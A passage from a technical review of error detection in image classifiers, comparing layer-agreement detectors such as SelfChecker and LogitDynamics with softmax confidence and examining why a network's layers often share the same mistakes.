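This kind of overfitting may lead the search to settle on worse layers than it could have found with more classifier errors to work from. It does not inflate the reported detection rates, because they come from separate test images. Repeating the search on different halves of the validation set would show how stable the choice is. To reduce the overfitting, the search could choose one subset of layers for all classes, which would give it ten times as many errors per choice on Fashion MNIST. It could also consider only unbroken runs of layers, of which a 16-layer network has just 136.

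The F1 score causes a different problem when a network is often wrong, because it doesn't count the right answers that a detector leaves unflagged. A detector that flagged every image would score 0.15 for the VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which is wrong on 8% of images, and 0.72 for a network that is wrong on 56%.

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, a 2022 extension of the method by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, includes such a network. It kept the layer search and added two combinations of dataset and network, one of which was a ConvNet that classified only 44% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. The detector caught 92% of the ConvNet's errors but also flagged 48% of its correct answers. This network alone raised the average false-alarm rate from 1.9% to 5.77%. Its weak layers probably contributed, but a search that directly limited false alarms would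 at least not have rewarded a choice of layers that produced so many.

### Substitute answers

Replacing flagged answers with SelfChecker's substitutes raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on the ten-class datasets but lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100.

A substitute answer always differs from the network's, so every false alarm replaces a right answer with a wrong one. On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker caught about 386 of VGG-16's errors and raised about 107 false alarms. The change in accuracy implies that it corrected about 131 of those errors (34%), slightly more than the number of right answers it replaced. On CIFAR-100, it caught about 2,797 errors but corrected only about 376 (13%), and it replaced 439 right answers with wrong ones.

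Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for the poor result on CIFAR-100. Picking the right class out of 100 is harder, and there were only 100 validation images per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They found that substitutes helped when there were more than 200 validation images per class.

The second check makes this shortage worse. It needs layers and a weight for every combination of network answer and candidate class, both for images the first vote flagged and for those it passed. With 100 classes, that makes 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 cases. There are only 10,000 validation images, so at least half the cases have no image.

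When the 2022 extension flags an image, a generative network produces a similar image that looks more like the training data, and the original network classifies that image instead. The extension no longer takes substitute answers from the layers.

### Choosing layers without labelled errors

A method can avoid the search by using every layer but giving unreliable ones less influence. When Di Salvo and colleagues averaged the probabilities from DINOv2's layers instead of counting votes, average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 88.4%, without any learned weights. On a set of car photographs, accuracy rose from 12.4% to 83.9%. Weak layers probably spread their probability over many classes, so they have little influence on an average. SelfChecker's first vote ignores how strongly each layer favours a class, so a layer that barely favours "banana" counts as much as one that strongly favours it.

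Di Salvo and colleagues also tried simple rules for choosing which layers to feed into their larger combined classifier. On nine of the harder datasets, its average accuracy was 85.6% with all layers, 85.3% with the deeper half and 84.7% with every second layer. The choice made little difference to classification accuracy, but a good set of layers for classifying images may be a poor one for detecting errors.

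*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found something similar for detecting robot failures. It trained failure detectors on the activations of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, using one of its 32 layers at a time. The better layers differed by only about 3 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes left unflagged. A detector that used the average activations of all layers did at least as well as the best single layer, scoring 85.2% on familiar tasks and 83.4% on new ones. It still needed examples of failure for training, but it didn't require searching for the best layer. However, a failed robot task is a different kind of error from a misclassified image.

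Averaging or pooling layers can work less well than using the output alone. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) tried to detect unfamiliar images with a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They computed one score per layer from its activations and combined the scores in three ways. When the unfamiliar images were similar to CIFAR-10, the output alone had an ROC area of 0.876, and the three combinations had areas of 0.665 to 0.851. Choosing the best hidden layer in hindsight gave 0.903, but this requires knowing which images are unfamiliar. Later layers tended to be best for detecting new classes, while early layers were often good at detecting corrupted images. Guglielmo and Masana found no simple rule for picking a layer in advance.

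Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, proposed a rule for choosing layers that requires only unlabelled familiar images. For each combination of layers, they averaged the layers' highest class probabilities for each image and sorted the averages into a histogram. They chose the combination whose histogram had the lowest entropy. Low entropy means that familiar images get similar scores, which should make unfamiliar ones stand out.

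One test used a CLIP model, with ImageNet as the familiar data and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 42.3% with the last layer alone to 30.7% with the chosen combination of layers. For a larger CLIP model, that share barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.1%. Combinations of three to six layers worked best, and the best ones differed between datasets. Random combinations did about as well on average, but their results varied more.

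This rule could fail for ordinary errors, because the images a network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies are both familiar. A combination that gave all of them nearly the same score would have very low entropy but could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

For ordinary errors, choosing layers by the accuracy of their auxiliary classifiers is more promising. This requires labelled images but no large collection of errors. SelfChecker could be run on the same network with the full search and then with only a few layers from around the start of Masarczyk and colleagues' tunnel, where that accuracy levels off. The comparison would show whether the full search improves the results enough to justify the extra work.

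## Does the pattern across layers add anything to the output's own confidence?

A detector that uses inner layers has to compete with softmax confidence, which comes with every answer and needs no extra classifiers, labelled errors or search for layers. Aketi and colleagues compared the two directly on the CIFAR datasets. They set the confidence threshold so that softmax confidence had the same false-alarm rate as their two-layer vote, then measured how many errors each caught:

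| Dataset and network | False-alarm rate of both | Detection rate, vote | Detection rate, softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 6.10% | 44% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.76% | 44% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 7.70% | 46% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 11.19% | 51% | 63% |

Softmax confidence beat the vote in all four comparisons. In 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it would catch about 100 more of VGG-16's 788 errors and about 125 more of ResNet-18's 576, with no extra false alarms. But the vote saved computation and caught 1 to 9 percentage points more of the manipulated images.

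### What a yes-or-no vote throws away

The vote uses only the top class from each layer and ignores its score. Suppose both inner layers and the last layer rank ice cream first, but the last layer gives it a probability of only 0.41. The vote accepts the answer, while softmax confidence would probably flag it. If one inner layer instead scores banana at 0.46 and ice cream at 0.44, the vote flags the picture even if the last layer gives ice cream a probability of 0.99.

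A vote also cannot rank the images it flags. It flagged 909 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for VGG-16, and 38% of them were errors. A reviewer with time to check only 200 of the flagged images would have to pick them at random and would find about 76 errors. With softmax confidence, the reviewer could start with the least confident answers.

The ROC area shows the cost of this. If ties count as half, a yes-or-no detector has an area of

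(1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

For the vote on VGG-16, this is (1 + 0.44 − 0.06)/2 = 0.69. Softmax confidence would have an area of only 0.75 if it were also reduced to a yes or no at the threshold in the table. As a graded score, it usually does much better on CIFAR-10, with an area of about 0.93 in Hendrycks and Gimpel's original tests. The vote's poor result therefore doesn't rule out useful information in the inner layers. A fairer test would give the layers a graded score too.

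### How strong is softmax confidence?

Hendrycks and Gimpel used a classifier's confidence as a baseline for detecting its errors, and hoped later detectors would surpass it. Their image classifiers' wrong answers had an average confidence of 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. Right answers usually had even higher confidence, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.87 and 0.97. Confidence also detected errors in text classification, with areas of 0.82 for film review sentiment and 0.89 to 0.91 for document subject.

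Later methods have struggled to beat softmax baselines. Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors from four research fields that had mostly used separate tests. They used six image datasets and several kinds of change to the images, such as blur or new subtypes of a class. Their main measure was the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. No published method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests.

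Jaeger and colleagues tested ConfidNet, among other methods, which SelfChecker had beaten in all ten comparisons. ConfidNet was slightly better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, with an average error rate of 0.53% against 0.56%, but much worse on wildlife photographs, with 14.3% against 6.2%. A detector that beats ConfidNet may therefore still do worse than softmax confidence. They did not test a detector based on layer agreement.

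*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports a similar result. None of the advanced methods it compared, including scores based on intermediate representations, consistently beat softmax confidence across datasets.

Shin and Kim (*A Canary in the Neural Mine*, 2026) tested 19 existing detectors, including softmax confidence, on ImageNet classifiers with corrupted or unusual images. On average, detectors that used only activations did worse than softmax confidence. For one vision transformer, softmax confidence had an ROC area of 0.854, and the best activation-based detector had 0.826. Distance to the nearest training images scored 0.494, no better than guessing.

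Rounding can also make softmax confidence look weaker than it is in a comparison. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds 0.99999999 up to exactly 1. Many confident answers then tie and can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the ROC area of softmax confidence from 0.949 to 0.859 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. A new detector could appear to win by 9 points only because the baseline was rounded. Storing the probabilities with 64 bits mostly solves the problem.

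### Learning from the outputs of every layer

In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) trained a second model, which they call a meta-model, to estimate the probability that the network's answer is right. Its inputs are the outputs of auxiliary classifiers throughout the network.

They split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into three groups: 30,000 to train a ResNet, 10,000 to train both the auxiliary classifiers and the meta-model, and 10,000 for tuning. Training the meta-model on images the ResNet had not trained on gave it more failures to learn from than the ResNet's own training images would have.

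The 17 linear auxiliary classifiers each produced ten class probabilities, so the meta-model received 170 numbers per image. Chen and colleagues sorted each set of ten by the network's final ranking of the classes, so the first number was always the probability for the network's final answer, the second for the runner-up, and so on. The meta-model could therefore learn a general pattern, such as a low probability for the final answer at layer 12, without learning it separately for each class.

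They tried two kinds of meta-model. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum s of the 170 numbers and turns it into a probability:

P(network is right) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. It can therefore learn how layers interact, for example that low support at one layer matters only when the runner-up is strong at another.

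Chen and colleagues also trained both kinds of meta-model on the network's ten final probabilities alone. This comparison separates the benefit of the inner layers from the benefit of training a detector on examples of failure. They ran it once with the original labels and once after replacing 30% of the labels with random wrong ones. The test labels were correct in both cases. The ROC areas on ordinary test images were:

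| Detector | Original labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Final output only, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Final output only, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| All layers, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All layers, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The inner layers added nothing with the original labels and made logistic regression worse, but they helped a lot with wrong labels. At a threshold that accepted 70% of correct answers, about 5% of the answers accepted by the all-layer gradient boosting detector were wrong, compared with 13% for softmax confidence.

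With the original labels, the gradient boosting model mostly used the probabilities the last classifier gave the final answer and the runner-up. With wrong labels, it made little use of that classifier and relied on layers 12 to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network's output reflected the label errors, while earlier layers still held more reliable information.

However, much of this gain could come from a better reading of one layer rather than from the pattern across layers. The auxiliary classifiers were trained on 10,000 images that the network had not been trained on. A single new classifier on layer 16, trained on those images, might have given a more reliable confidence than the network's damaged output. Comparing the full meta-model with one that used only this classifier would show how much the other layers contributed.

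Dissector, another detector that SelfChecker's developers used for comparison, scores support for the final answer without learning from examples of failure. It trains a small sub-model on each of several layers. The support from layer l for the final answer ŷ is

supportₗ = pₗ(ŷ) / (pₗ(ŷ) + highest probability that layer l gives any other class)

Support is above 0.5 if the layer favours the final answer and below 0.5 if it favours another class. Dissector then averages the support over the layers, giving later layers more weight. Suppose the final answer is ice cream. An early layer gives ice cream 0.30 and banana 0.60, so its support is 0.33. A later layer gives them 0.45 and 0.30, so its support is 0.60. With weights of 1 and 2, the average is 0.51.

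This score reflects how narrowly one class leads at a layer, which a vote does not. Dissector's mean area under the ROC curve was 0.8935, while softmax confidence had areas of 0.87 to 0.97 in Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests. The networks and datasets differ, so these figures cannot show whether Dissector does better than softmax confidence on the same answers.

### Measuring how an answer wavers

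In *LogitDynamics*, Beigelman and Freiman (2026) tested whether changes in the predicted class between layers help detect errors in a vision transformer. They froze ViT-Large and trained a linear auxiliary classifier on each of its last L blocks. Adding the network's own output at the end gives L + 1 sets of logits.

Beigelman and Freiman took from each set the logit of the final answer and the K highest logits among the other classes. They added seven statistics that describe how stable the leading classes are. A linear classifier used all these numbers to predict whether the final answer was wrong. They chose L and K by testing different values on separate validation images.

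Three of the statistics show the idea well. Let cᵢ be the class with the highest logit at position i, for i = 1, …, L+1, where c_{L+1} is the final answer.

The switch rate is the share of steps at which the leading class changes:

switch rate = (number of positions ℓ from 1 to L where c_ℓ ≠ c_{ℓ+1}) / L

The commitment depth is a version of Baldock and colleagues' prediction depth, computed with linear classifiers and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

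commitment depth = (ℓ* − 1) / L

Here ℓ* is the first position from which the final answer stays in the lead.

The top-1 entropy measures how evenly the lead is spread over different classes. If p(c) is the share of positions at which class c leads, then

top-1 entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

With five auxiliary classifiers and the final output, two pictures that the network calls ice cream could have these values:

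| | Stable picture | Wavering picture |
|---|---|---|
| Leading classes in order | Lemon, then ice cream five times | Banana, banana, ice cream, banana, ice cream, ice cream |
| Switch rate | 1/5 = 0.2 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Commitment depth | (2 − 1)/5 = 0.2 | (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8 |
| Top-1 entropy | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The statistics measure different things. If banana led three times and then ice cream led three times, the entropy would be 0.69, the same as for the wavering picture. But the switch rate would be only 0.2 and the commitment depth 0.6, because the answer would change only once.

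The other four statistics are the number of different leading classes, the share of positions where the most common one leads, the number of classes that ever enter the top K, and the overlap between the top K classes at neighbouring positions.

Beigelman and Freiman compared the method with several scores based on the final logits. The most informative comparison is with a linear classifier trained on the K highest final logits, because it also learns from examples of failure but uses no inner layers. They report precision-recall areas with errors as positives:

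| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 (photographs of scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's error rate (chance level) | 20.3% | 6.9% | 44.5% |
| Entropy of the final probabilities | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
| Margin between the top two final logits | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Classifier on the top K final logits | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

LogitDynamics outperformed the classifier on final logits by 0.036 on ImageNet and 0.027 on CIFAR-100, but did worse by 0.005 on Places365. On CIFAR-100, it outperformed the simple margin, the strongest competing method, by 0.023.

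The ImageNet result is the most convincing of the three because its test set contained about 1,500 errors. The CIFAR-100 test set had only 1,500 images and about 104 errors, so a lead of 0.023 could well be due to chance.

### Did the inner layers have extra labels?

LogitDynamics also had an advantage in training data. Beigelman and Freiman trained the auxiliary classifiers on the true labels of 68% of the images in the ImageNet and Places365 validation sets and about 60% of those in the CIFAR-100 test set. For ImageNet, that is 34,000 images. They used a separate set of about 6,400 images to train the classifier that predicts errors.

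A detector that uses only the final logits has no auxiliary classifiers, so it does not benefit from those 34,000 labels. Some of LogitDynamics' lead may therefore come from fitting new classifiers to images like those in the test rather than from the inner layers. To separate the two effects, one could train a new classifier on the last layer's activations with the same labels, then give its logits to the baseline. Training the baseline's error predictor on the 34,000 images as well would make the comparison fairer.

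The extra labels matter even more when the detector is applied to a new dataset. Beigelman and Freiman trained the error predictor on one dataset and tested it on the others, and LogitDynamics lost less performance than the other methods. But they trained new auxiliary classifiers on the true labels of each target dataset. Using the method on new images would therefore require thousands of labels first, while the final logits would be available without them.

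Another of their experiments avoids this problem. It compares LogitDynamics with and without the seven stability statistics, keeping the auxiliary classifiers and their logits in both versions. Adding the statistics lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.0107 on average on the dataset used to train the error predictor, but raised it by 0.0155 on other datasets.

On familiar data, LogitDynamics' gains came from the layers' logits and not from the stability statistics, which measure wavering. Its average lead over the classifier on final logits was 0.019 across the three datasets, and would have been about 0.030 without those statistics. Redundancy with the logits doesn't explain this, because the linear error predictor can't compute the statistics from a weighted sum of logits. Counting switches requires comparing which class has the highest logit at each layer.

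The small gain on other datasets suggests that wavering may be a more general sign of error than particular logit values, which can differ in scale between datasets. Beigelman and Freiman offer a similar explanation. But with three datasets, the average covers only six combinations of training and test data.

### Better ranking without better probabilities

Internal activations can also help detect some kinds of error but not others. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida tested this in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) with object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a picture and label them. They compared two ways of estimating whether a box was wrong. One used the detector's output and the box's size and position, and the other also used the detector's internal features.

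They ran the comparison in 16 conditions, covering two datasets, two pairs of random seeds and four stages of training. Averaged over the types of error, the internal features improved the precision-recall area in 15 of the 16. But the result depended strongly on the type:

| Type of error | Conditions in which internal features helped |
|---|---|
| Box around background | 16 of 16 |
| Duplicate box | 16 of 16 |
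| Badly placed box | 16 of 16 |
| Wrong class and badly placed box | 12 of 16 |
| Wrong class only | 2 of 16 |

The last type is closest to an ordinary misclassification, and the internal features hardly ever helped with it. They helped more with badly placed boxes, perhaps because the class probabilities lack information about where an object ends. Nakaya and colleagues used the features directly and did not measure agreement between layers.

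The features also seldom improved calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If an estimator gives each of 100 boxes a 30% chance of being wrong, about 30 of them should be wrong. A direct measure of calibration error improved in only 3 of the 16 conditions. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), improved in 4. The log-likelihood improved in 5.

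A detector can rank errors well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving a set of accurate error probabilities makes them all too low but leaves the ranking unchanged. A reviewer who checks the 100 most suspicious answers needs only the ranking. But a user who wants to accept only answers with less than a 5% chance of error needs accurate probabilities, or labelled data to set the threshold.

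### Testing agreement at equal confidence

Layer agreement can predict errors without adding any information beyond the network's confidence, because low confidence, like image difficulty, could be correlated with both errors and disagreement. The right test is whether agreement predicts errors among inputs of equal confidence.

Suppose a network classifies 400 images with a confidence of about 0.7 and gets 120 wrong. The layers disagree on 100 of the images. If 30 of those 100 are wrong, the error rate is 30% whether the layers agree or not, and disagreement adds nothing to the confidence. If 50 are wrong, the error rate is 50% when the layers disagree and 23% when they agree, so disagreement adds a lot. Repeating this comparison at every level of confidence would show where layer agreement is useful.

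Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, state the condition formally for a related signal. They made six mild changes to each image, such as rotating it by two degrees or blurring it slightly, and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same. Their argument carries over to layers. Let z be the final logits and A any measure of layer agreement. If

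P(right | z, A) = P(right | z)

then no detector that uses both z and A can have a higher ROC area than the best detector that uses z alone.

The condition uses all the final logits rather than a single confidence score. On ImageNet, LogitDynamics beat the entropy of the final probabilities by 0.069, but the classifier on the top K final logits, which uses no inner layers, accounted for 0.033 of that gain, almost half. Comparing LogitDynamics only with a single confidence score would therefore have credited the inner layers with information already in the output.

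Kalita and Singh's results show that a signal can detect errors well above chance on its own and still add little to the output's confidence. Across 16 combinations of dataset and convolutional network, the share of changed images that kept the same answer had an ROC area of 0.700 for detecting errors, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, the share's area was 0.508, which is no better than guessing, while the margin between the top two logits had an area of 0.773. Adding the share to a detector that already used confidence and margin changed the detector's area by only 0.001.

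They also compared images with similar margins and measured how far the small changes moved the logits. This predicted errors with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. Consistency therefore added almost nothing about errors that wasn't already in the output.

Shin and Kim found a similar overlap for activations. For a vision transformer, they raised the ROC area by 5.6 percentage points by comparing an image's last-layer activations with those of training images in its predicted class rather than all training images. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points once they combined the score with softmax confidence.

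They then designed a detector, CANARY, to find what confidence misses. It removes the 512 directions in which the last layer's activations vary most, since these mainly separate the classes. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. The combined score is

S = w ln(s_conf) + (1 − w) ln(s_dist)

where s_conf is the share of correctly classified validation images whose confidence is no higher than the new image's, and s_dist is the share whose distance is greater. Lower values of S are more suspicious. Take two images with the same s_conf of 0.20 and a weight w of 0.8. If one has unusual activations, with an s_dist of 0.02, its score is −2.07. If the other has typical activations, with an s_dist of 0.50, its score is −1.43. CANARY thus ranks images of equal confidence by their activations.

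Combining CANARY with the output's confidence helped little where confidence was already reliable. For the transformer, the average ROC area rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545, and the best weight on confidence was 0.95. For EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence was less reliable, the area rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406, and the best weight was 0.70. Shin and Kim saw the same trend in two versions of one transformer, where the version with less reliable confidence gained 0.42 points and the other gained 0.08. CANARY uses only the last hidden layer, so these results do not test agreement between layers.

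Other results also suggest that extra signals help mainly when the output's confidence is misleading. Chen and colleagues found that inner layers helped only after training with wrong labels. Kalita and Singh's consistency score distinguished attacked images from normal ones with an ROC area of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence, which is worse than guessing. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) combined softmax confidence with a second score for unfamiliar inputs. The second score helped when those inputs were very different from the training data, but only slightly when they were similar.

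The closest evidence on layer agreement itself is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' work, the layers added nothing to the final output on CIFAR-10 when the labels were correct. LogitDynamics showed a gain on ImageNet, but it used extra labels, and its measures of wavering did not help on that dataset. Gorbett and Blanchard's detector worked on images with confidence above 0.99999, but it used only one layer, and the test mixed ordinary errors with other faulty inputs.

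A direct test would train a detector on the final logits, group new images by their predicted risk of error, and then compare error rates within each group between images on which the layers agree and images on which they disagree. Any auxiliary classifiers would need to be trained on the same labelled images as the detector. The test would also need many confident errors, which are rare. Kalita and Singh had about 15 errors among 600 confident answers in each run. With so few errors, the area under the ROC curve typically varies by about 0.08 by chance. Reducing that to 0.02 would require roughly 240 errors, or nearly 10,000 confident answers at the same error rate. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images should be enough.

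## When do the layers agree on a wrong answer?

A detector based on layer agreement misses an error whenever every layer it checks makes the same error. This would be very rare if layers made their mistakes independently. Six independent classifiers that were each wrong on 20% of images would all be wrong on about 6 images in 100,000.

Layers are far from independent, though. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, and the layers' auxiliary classifiers learn from the same images and labels, so any fault in that data affects all the classifiers.

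### How many votes do the layers amount to?

Suppose n classifiers are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them being right is r. From the variance of a sum of correlated votes, which *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives, the variance of their average is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent votes, r is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would vary by the same amount:

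effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. With 12 layers and a correlation of 0.6, it gives 12/(1 + 11 × 0.6) = 12/7.6, or about 1.6 votes. Adding layers would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or about 1.67 here. The formula is only a rough guide for layers, since it assumes all votes are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated. Early layers are less accurate than late ones, and neighbouring layers are probably more alike than distant ones.

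*LE-GDA* (Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often classifiers on different layers of a frozen CLIP network are wrong together, using 11 image datasets with 16 labelled training images per class. Two classifiers typically erred on the same image 4.1 to 4.9 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If each classifier is wrong on 15% of images, this implies a correlation of 0.54 to 0.68 between their errors. If each is wrong on 10%, the correlation is 0.34 to 0.43. Some of the overlap comes from a text-based classifier whose scores were added to every layer's scores.

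The study also included a control group of classifiers that all used CLIP's last layer but had different settings. Joint errors in this group were 4.5 to 6.9 times as common as they would be if the classifiers erred independently, so using different layers did reduce the overlap. On 5% to 8% of the test images that the standard last-layer classifier got wrong, at least one classifier in the multi-layer group was right, compared with 2% to 4% for the control group. Around half of these recovered answers could therefore come from refitting a classifier on the same layer rather than from information in other layers.

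### Do separately trained networks make different errors?

Networks trained separately for the same task, called an ensemble, should overlap less in their errors than the layers of a single network. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) counted shared errors on CIFAR-10 in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*. Pairs of ResNets trained from different random starting weights gave the same wrong answer on 10.5% of test images and two different wrong answers on 8.1%. So when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 56% of the time, compared with 11% if each had picked one of the nine wrong classes at random.

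These figures also show how well a second network could detect errors. Each network was wrong on at least 18.6% of images, so its partner repeated at most 56% of its errors. Flagging every disagreement would catch the rest, at least 44%. Hepburn and colleagues also tested networks from the same local minimum, meaning that blending their weights gives a network about as good as either. These networks gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of images and different wrong answers on 4.5%, so flagging disagreements would be guaranteed to catch only 19% of errors.

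Even very different kinds of model can share errors. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten models, including a random forest, convolutional networks and transformers, to identify land cover in an aerial image of farmland. The sets of pixels misclassified by two models overlapped by 47% on average. In one training run, all ten models misclassified 1,779 of the 39,191 test pixels. If each model had been wrong on 40% of pixels independently of the others, all ten would have misclassified only about four. In 83% of the wrong predictions on the 1,779 pixels, the model mistook one particular class for another. The two classes reflect light in similar ways, and changing the model did not solve this problem.

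Kohli asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. Item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of this shortfall.

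All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was usually right (290 items, or 91%). But if their votes had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost certainly have been right.

Other groups of models give similar numbers. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 language-model judges amounted to 2.6 independent votes, with an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Hidden Clones* (2026), using a related measure, reports that 17 vision-language models amounted to 2.9. If separately trained models amount to only two or three independent votes, a dozen layers of one network are unlikely to amount to many more.

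### Wrong and disputed labels

Sometimes the layers agree on an answer that counts as wrong only because the dataset's label is wrong. One example, from Papernot and McDaniel, is a handwritten 4 labelled 9. Baldock and colleagues group mislabelled images with images of birds that look like airplanes. In both cases, the layers settle early on a class other than the label.

Mislabelled test images limit the detection rate that a good detector can reach, and the limit matters more as networks improve. Suppose 50 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test labels were wrong and the network gave the true class each time, with all layers agreeing. Those 50 images would make up 6% of the 788 errors that Aketi and colleagues counted for VGG-16, but 38% of the 132 that Di Salvo and colleagues counted for DINOv2. Disputed labels also limit the detection rate. A third of Kohli's items were those on which people disagreed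 most, so some of the 29 unanimous "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share.

If labellers consistently confused two species of bird, the network and all its auxiliary classifiers would learn the same confusion. Chen and colleagues found that inner layers helped most when 30% of the training labels were wrong, but those labels were wrong at random, so the errors had no pattern for the layers to learn. Repeating the experiment with labels swapped between two similar classes would show whether inner layers still help.

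### Misleading cues

A network can learn to rely on a cue that often appears with a class in the training data but doesn't define it, such as a grassy background in pictures of cows. If early layers pick up the cue, every later layer can rely on it too.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* with pairs of small images, one above the other. The network was meant to recognise whether the lower image showed a coat or a dress. The upper image was a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched the class. A ResNet-18 reached 99.95% accuracy on new pairs of this kind, but because it had learned the digit and ignored the clothes, its accuracy was only 50.75% when the upper image was blank, which is no better than guessing.

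When the upper image was an airplane or a car, accuracy without it was 98.95%, so the network had learned to recognise the clothes. Prediction depth explains the difference. The layers settled at an average depth of 2.2 for the digits, 3.9 for the clothes and 6.8 for the airplanes and cars. The network relied on the upper image only when it was easier to recognise than the clothes.

If unusually many images in a dataset settle in the first layers, Murali and colleagues suggest checking whether the network has learned a misleading cue, even though early settling is usually taken as a sign that an answer is right. They did not test images whose cue pointed to the wrong class, where one would expect the layers to settle early on a wrong answer.

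How early the layers are affected depends on the cue. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added artificial cues to chest X-rays of patients with a disease and trained a ResNet-18 on them. When the cue was faint noise over the whole image, the network detected the disease in every diseased patient whose X-ray had the noise and in none whose X-ray lacked it. Linear classifiers on its layers, even the earliest, were far more confident than those on a network trained without the cue. When the cue was a small square, this overconfidence mostly appeared in later layers.

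Boland and colleagues measured confidence rather than agreement, but their results suggest that early layers may disagree with the output when a cue is local, though not when it is spread over the whole image. Early layers can also pick up cues in sound. *SpurAudio* (2026) compared how well networks recognise sounds with familiar and changed backgrounds. With five examples per class, a ResNet's accuracy on changed backgrounds was already 5 to 8 percentage points lower at the first block and about 10 points lower at the last layer.

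Layers can contribute to such errors by picking up a misleading cue or by losing useful information, and *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) separates the two. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained some blocks of layers in each network on images with a misleading cue and the others on images without it. One of their datasets showed land and water birds, with backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. When the early blocks learn from clean images and the later ones from misleading images, any drop in errors shows how much the early blocks had contributed by picking up the cue. With the reverse arrangement, the errors that remain show how much useful information the early blocks had lost.

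Early layers contributed mostly by picking up the cue, and deeper layers by losing the features that really identify the class. No single block caused the whole effect. An early layer may still contain the bird's features as well as the background, so one possible remedy is to train an auxiliary classifier on that layer, using images with mixed backgrounds. The classifier could learn to use the bird and disagree with the network's answer. But the best layer for this would be hard to predict, because the dataset and type of network explained 87% of the variation in where networks picked up the cue.

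### Layers that learn to agree

Training can also directly make layers agree. In Püttschneider and colleagues' jointly trained network, the inner predictions converged early, which left few layers that could reveal a late mistake.

Training auxiliary classifiers to imitate the network's output should make this worse. Suppose the training data includes the banana picture, which the network labels "ice cream". An auxiliary classifier trained on the true label reduces its loss by giving more probability to "banana", while one trained on the network's output reduces its loss by copying "ice cream". The second classifier would learn to predict the network's answers, including the wrong ones, so it would be bad at revealing the network's errors.

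Training a network to imitate another can help if the other network does not have the same fault. Boland and colleagues trained a second X-ray network to match, at every layer, the probabilities of a network trained on a small set of X-rays without the cue. The gap in detection rates between diseased patients with and without the cue fell from 100 percentage points to 38 when the cue was noise, and to 8 when it was a square in the centre.

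No study seems to have directly compared error detection using auxiliary classifiers trained on a frozen network, trained jointly with the network, and trained to imitate its outputs. The effect of imitation would be simple to test by freezing the network and training one set of auxiliary classifiers on labels and another on the network's outputs for the same images. Both sets would then have the same errors to detect.

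### Unusual and unfamiliar inputs

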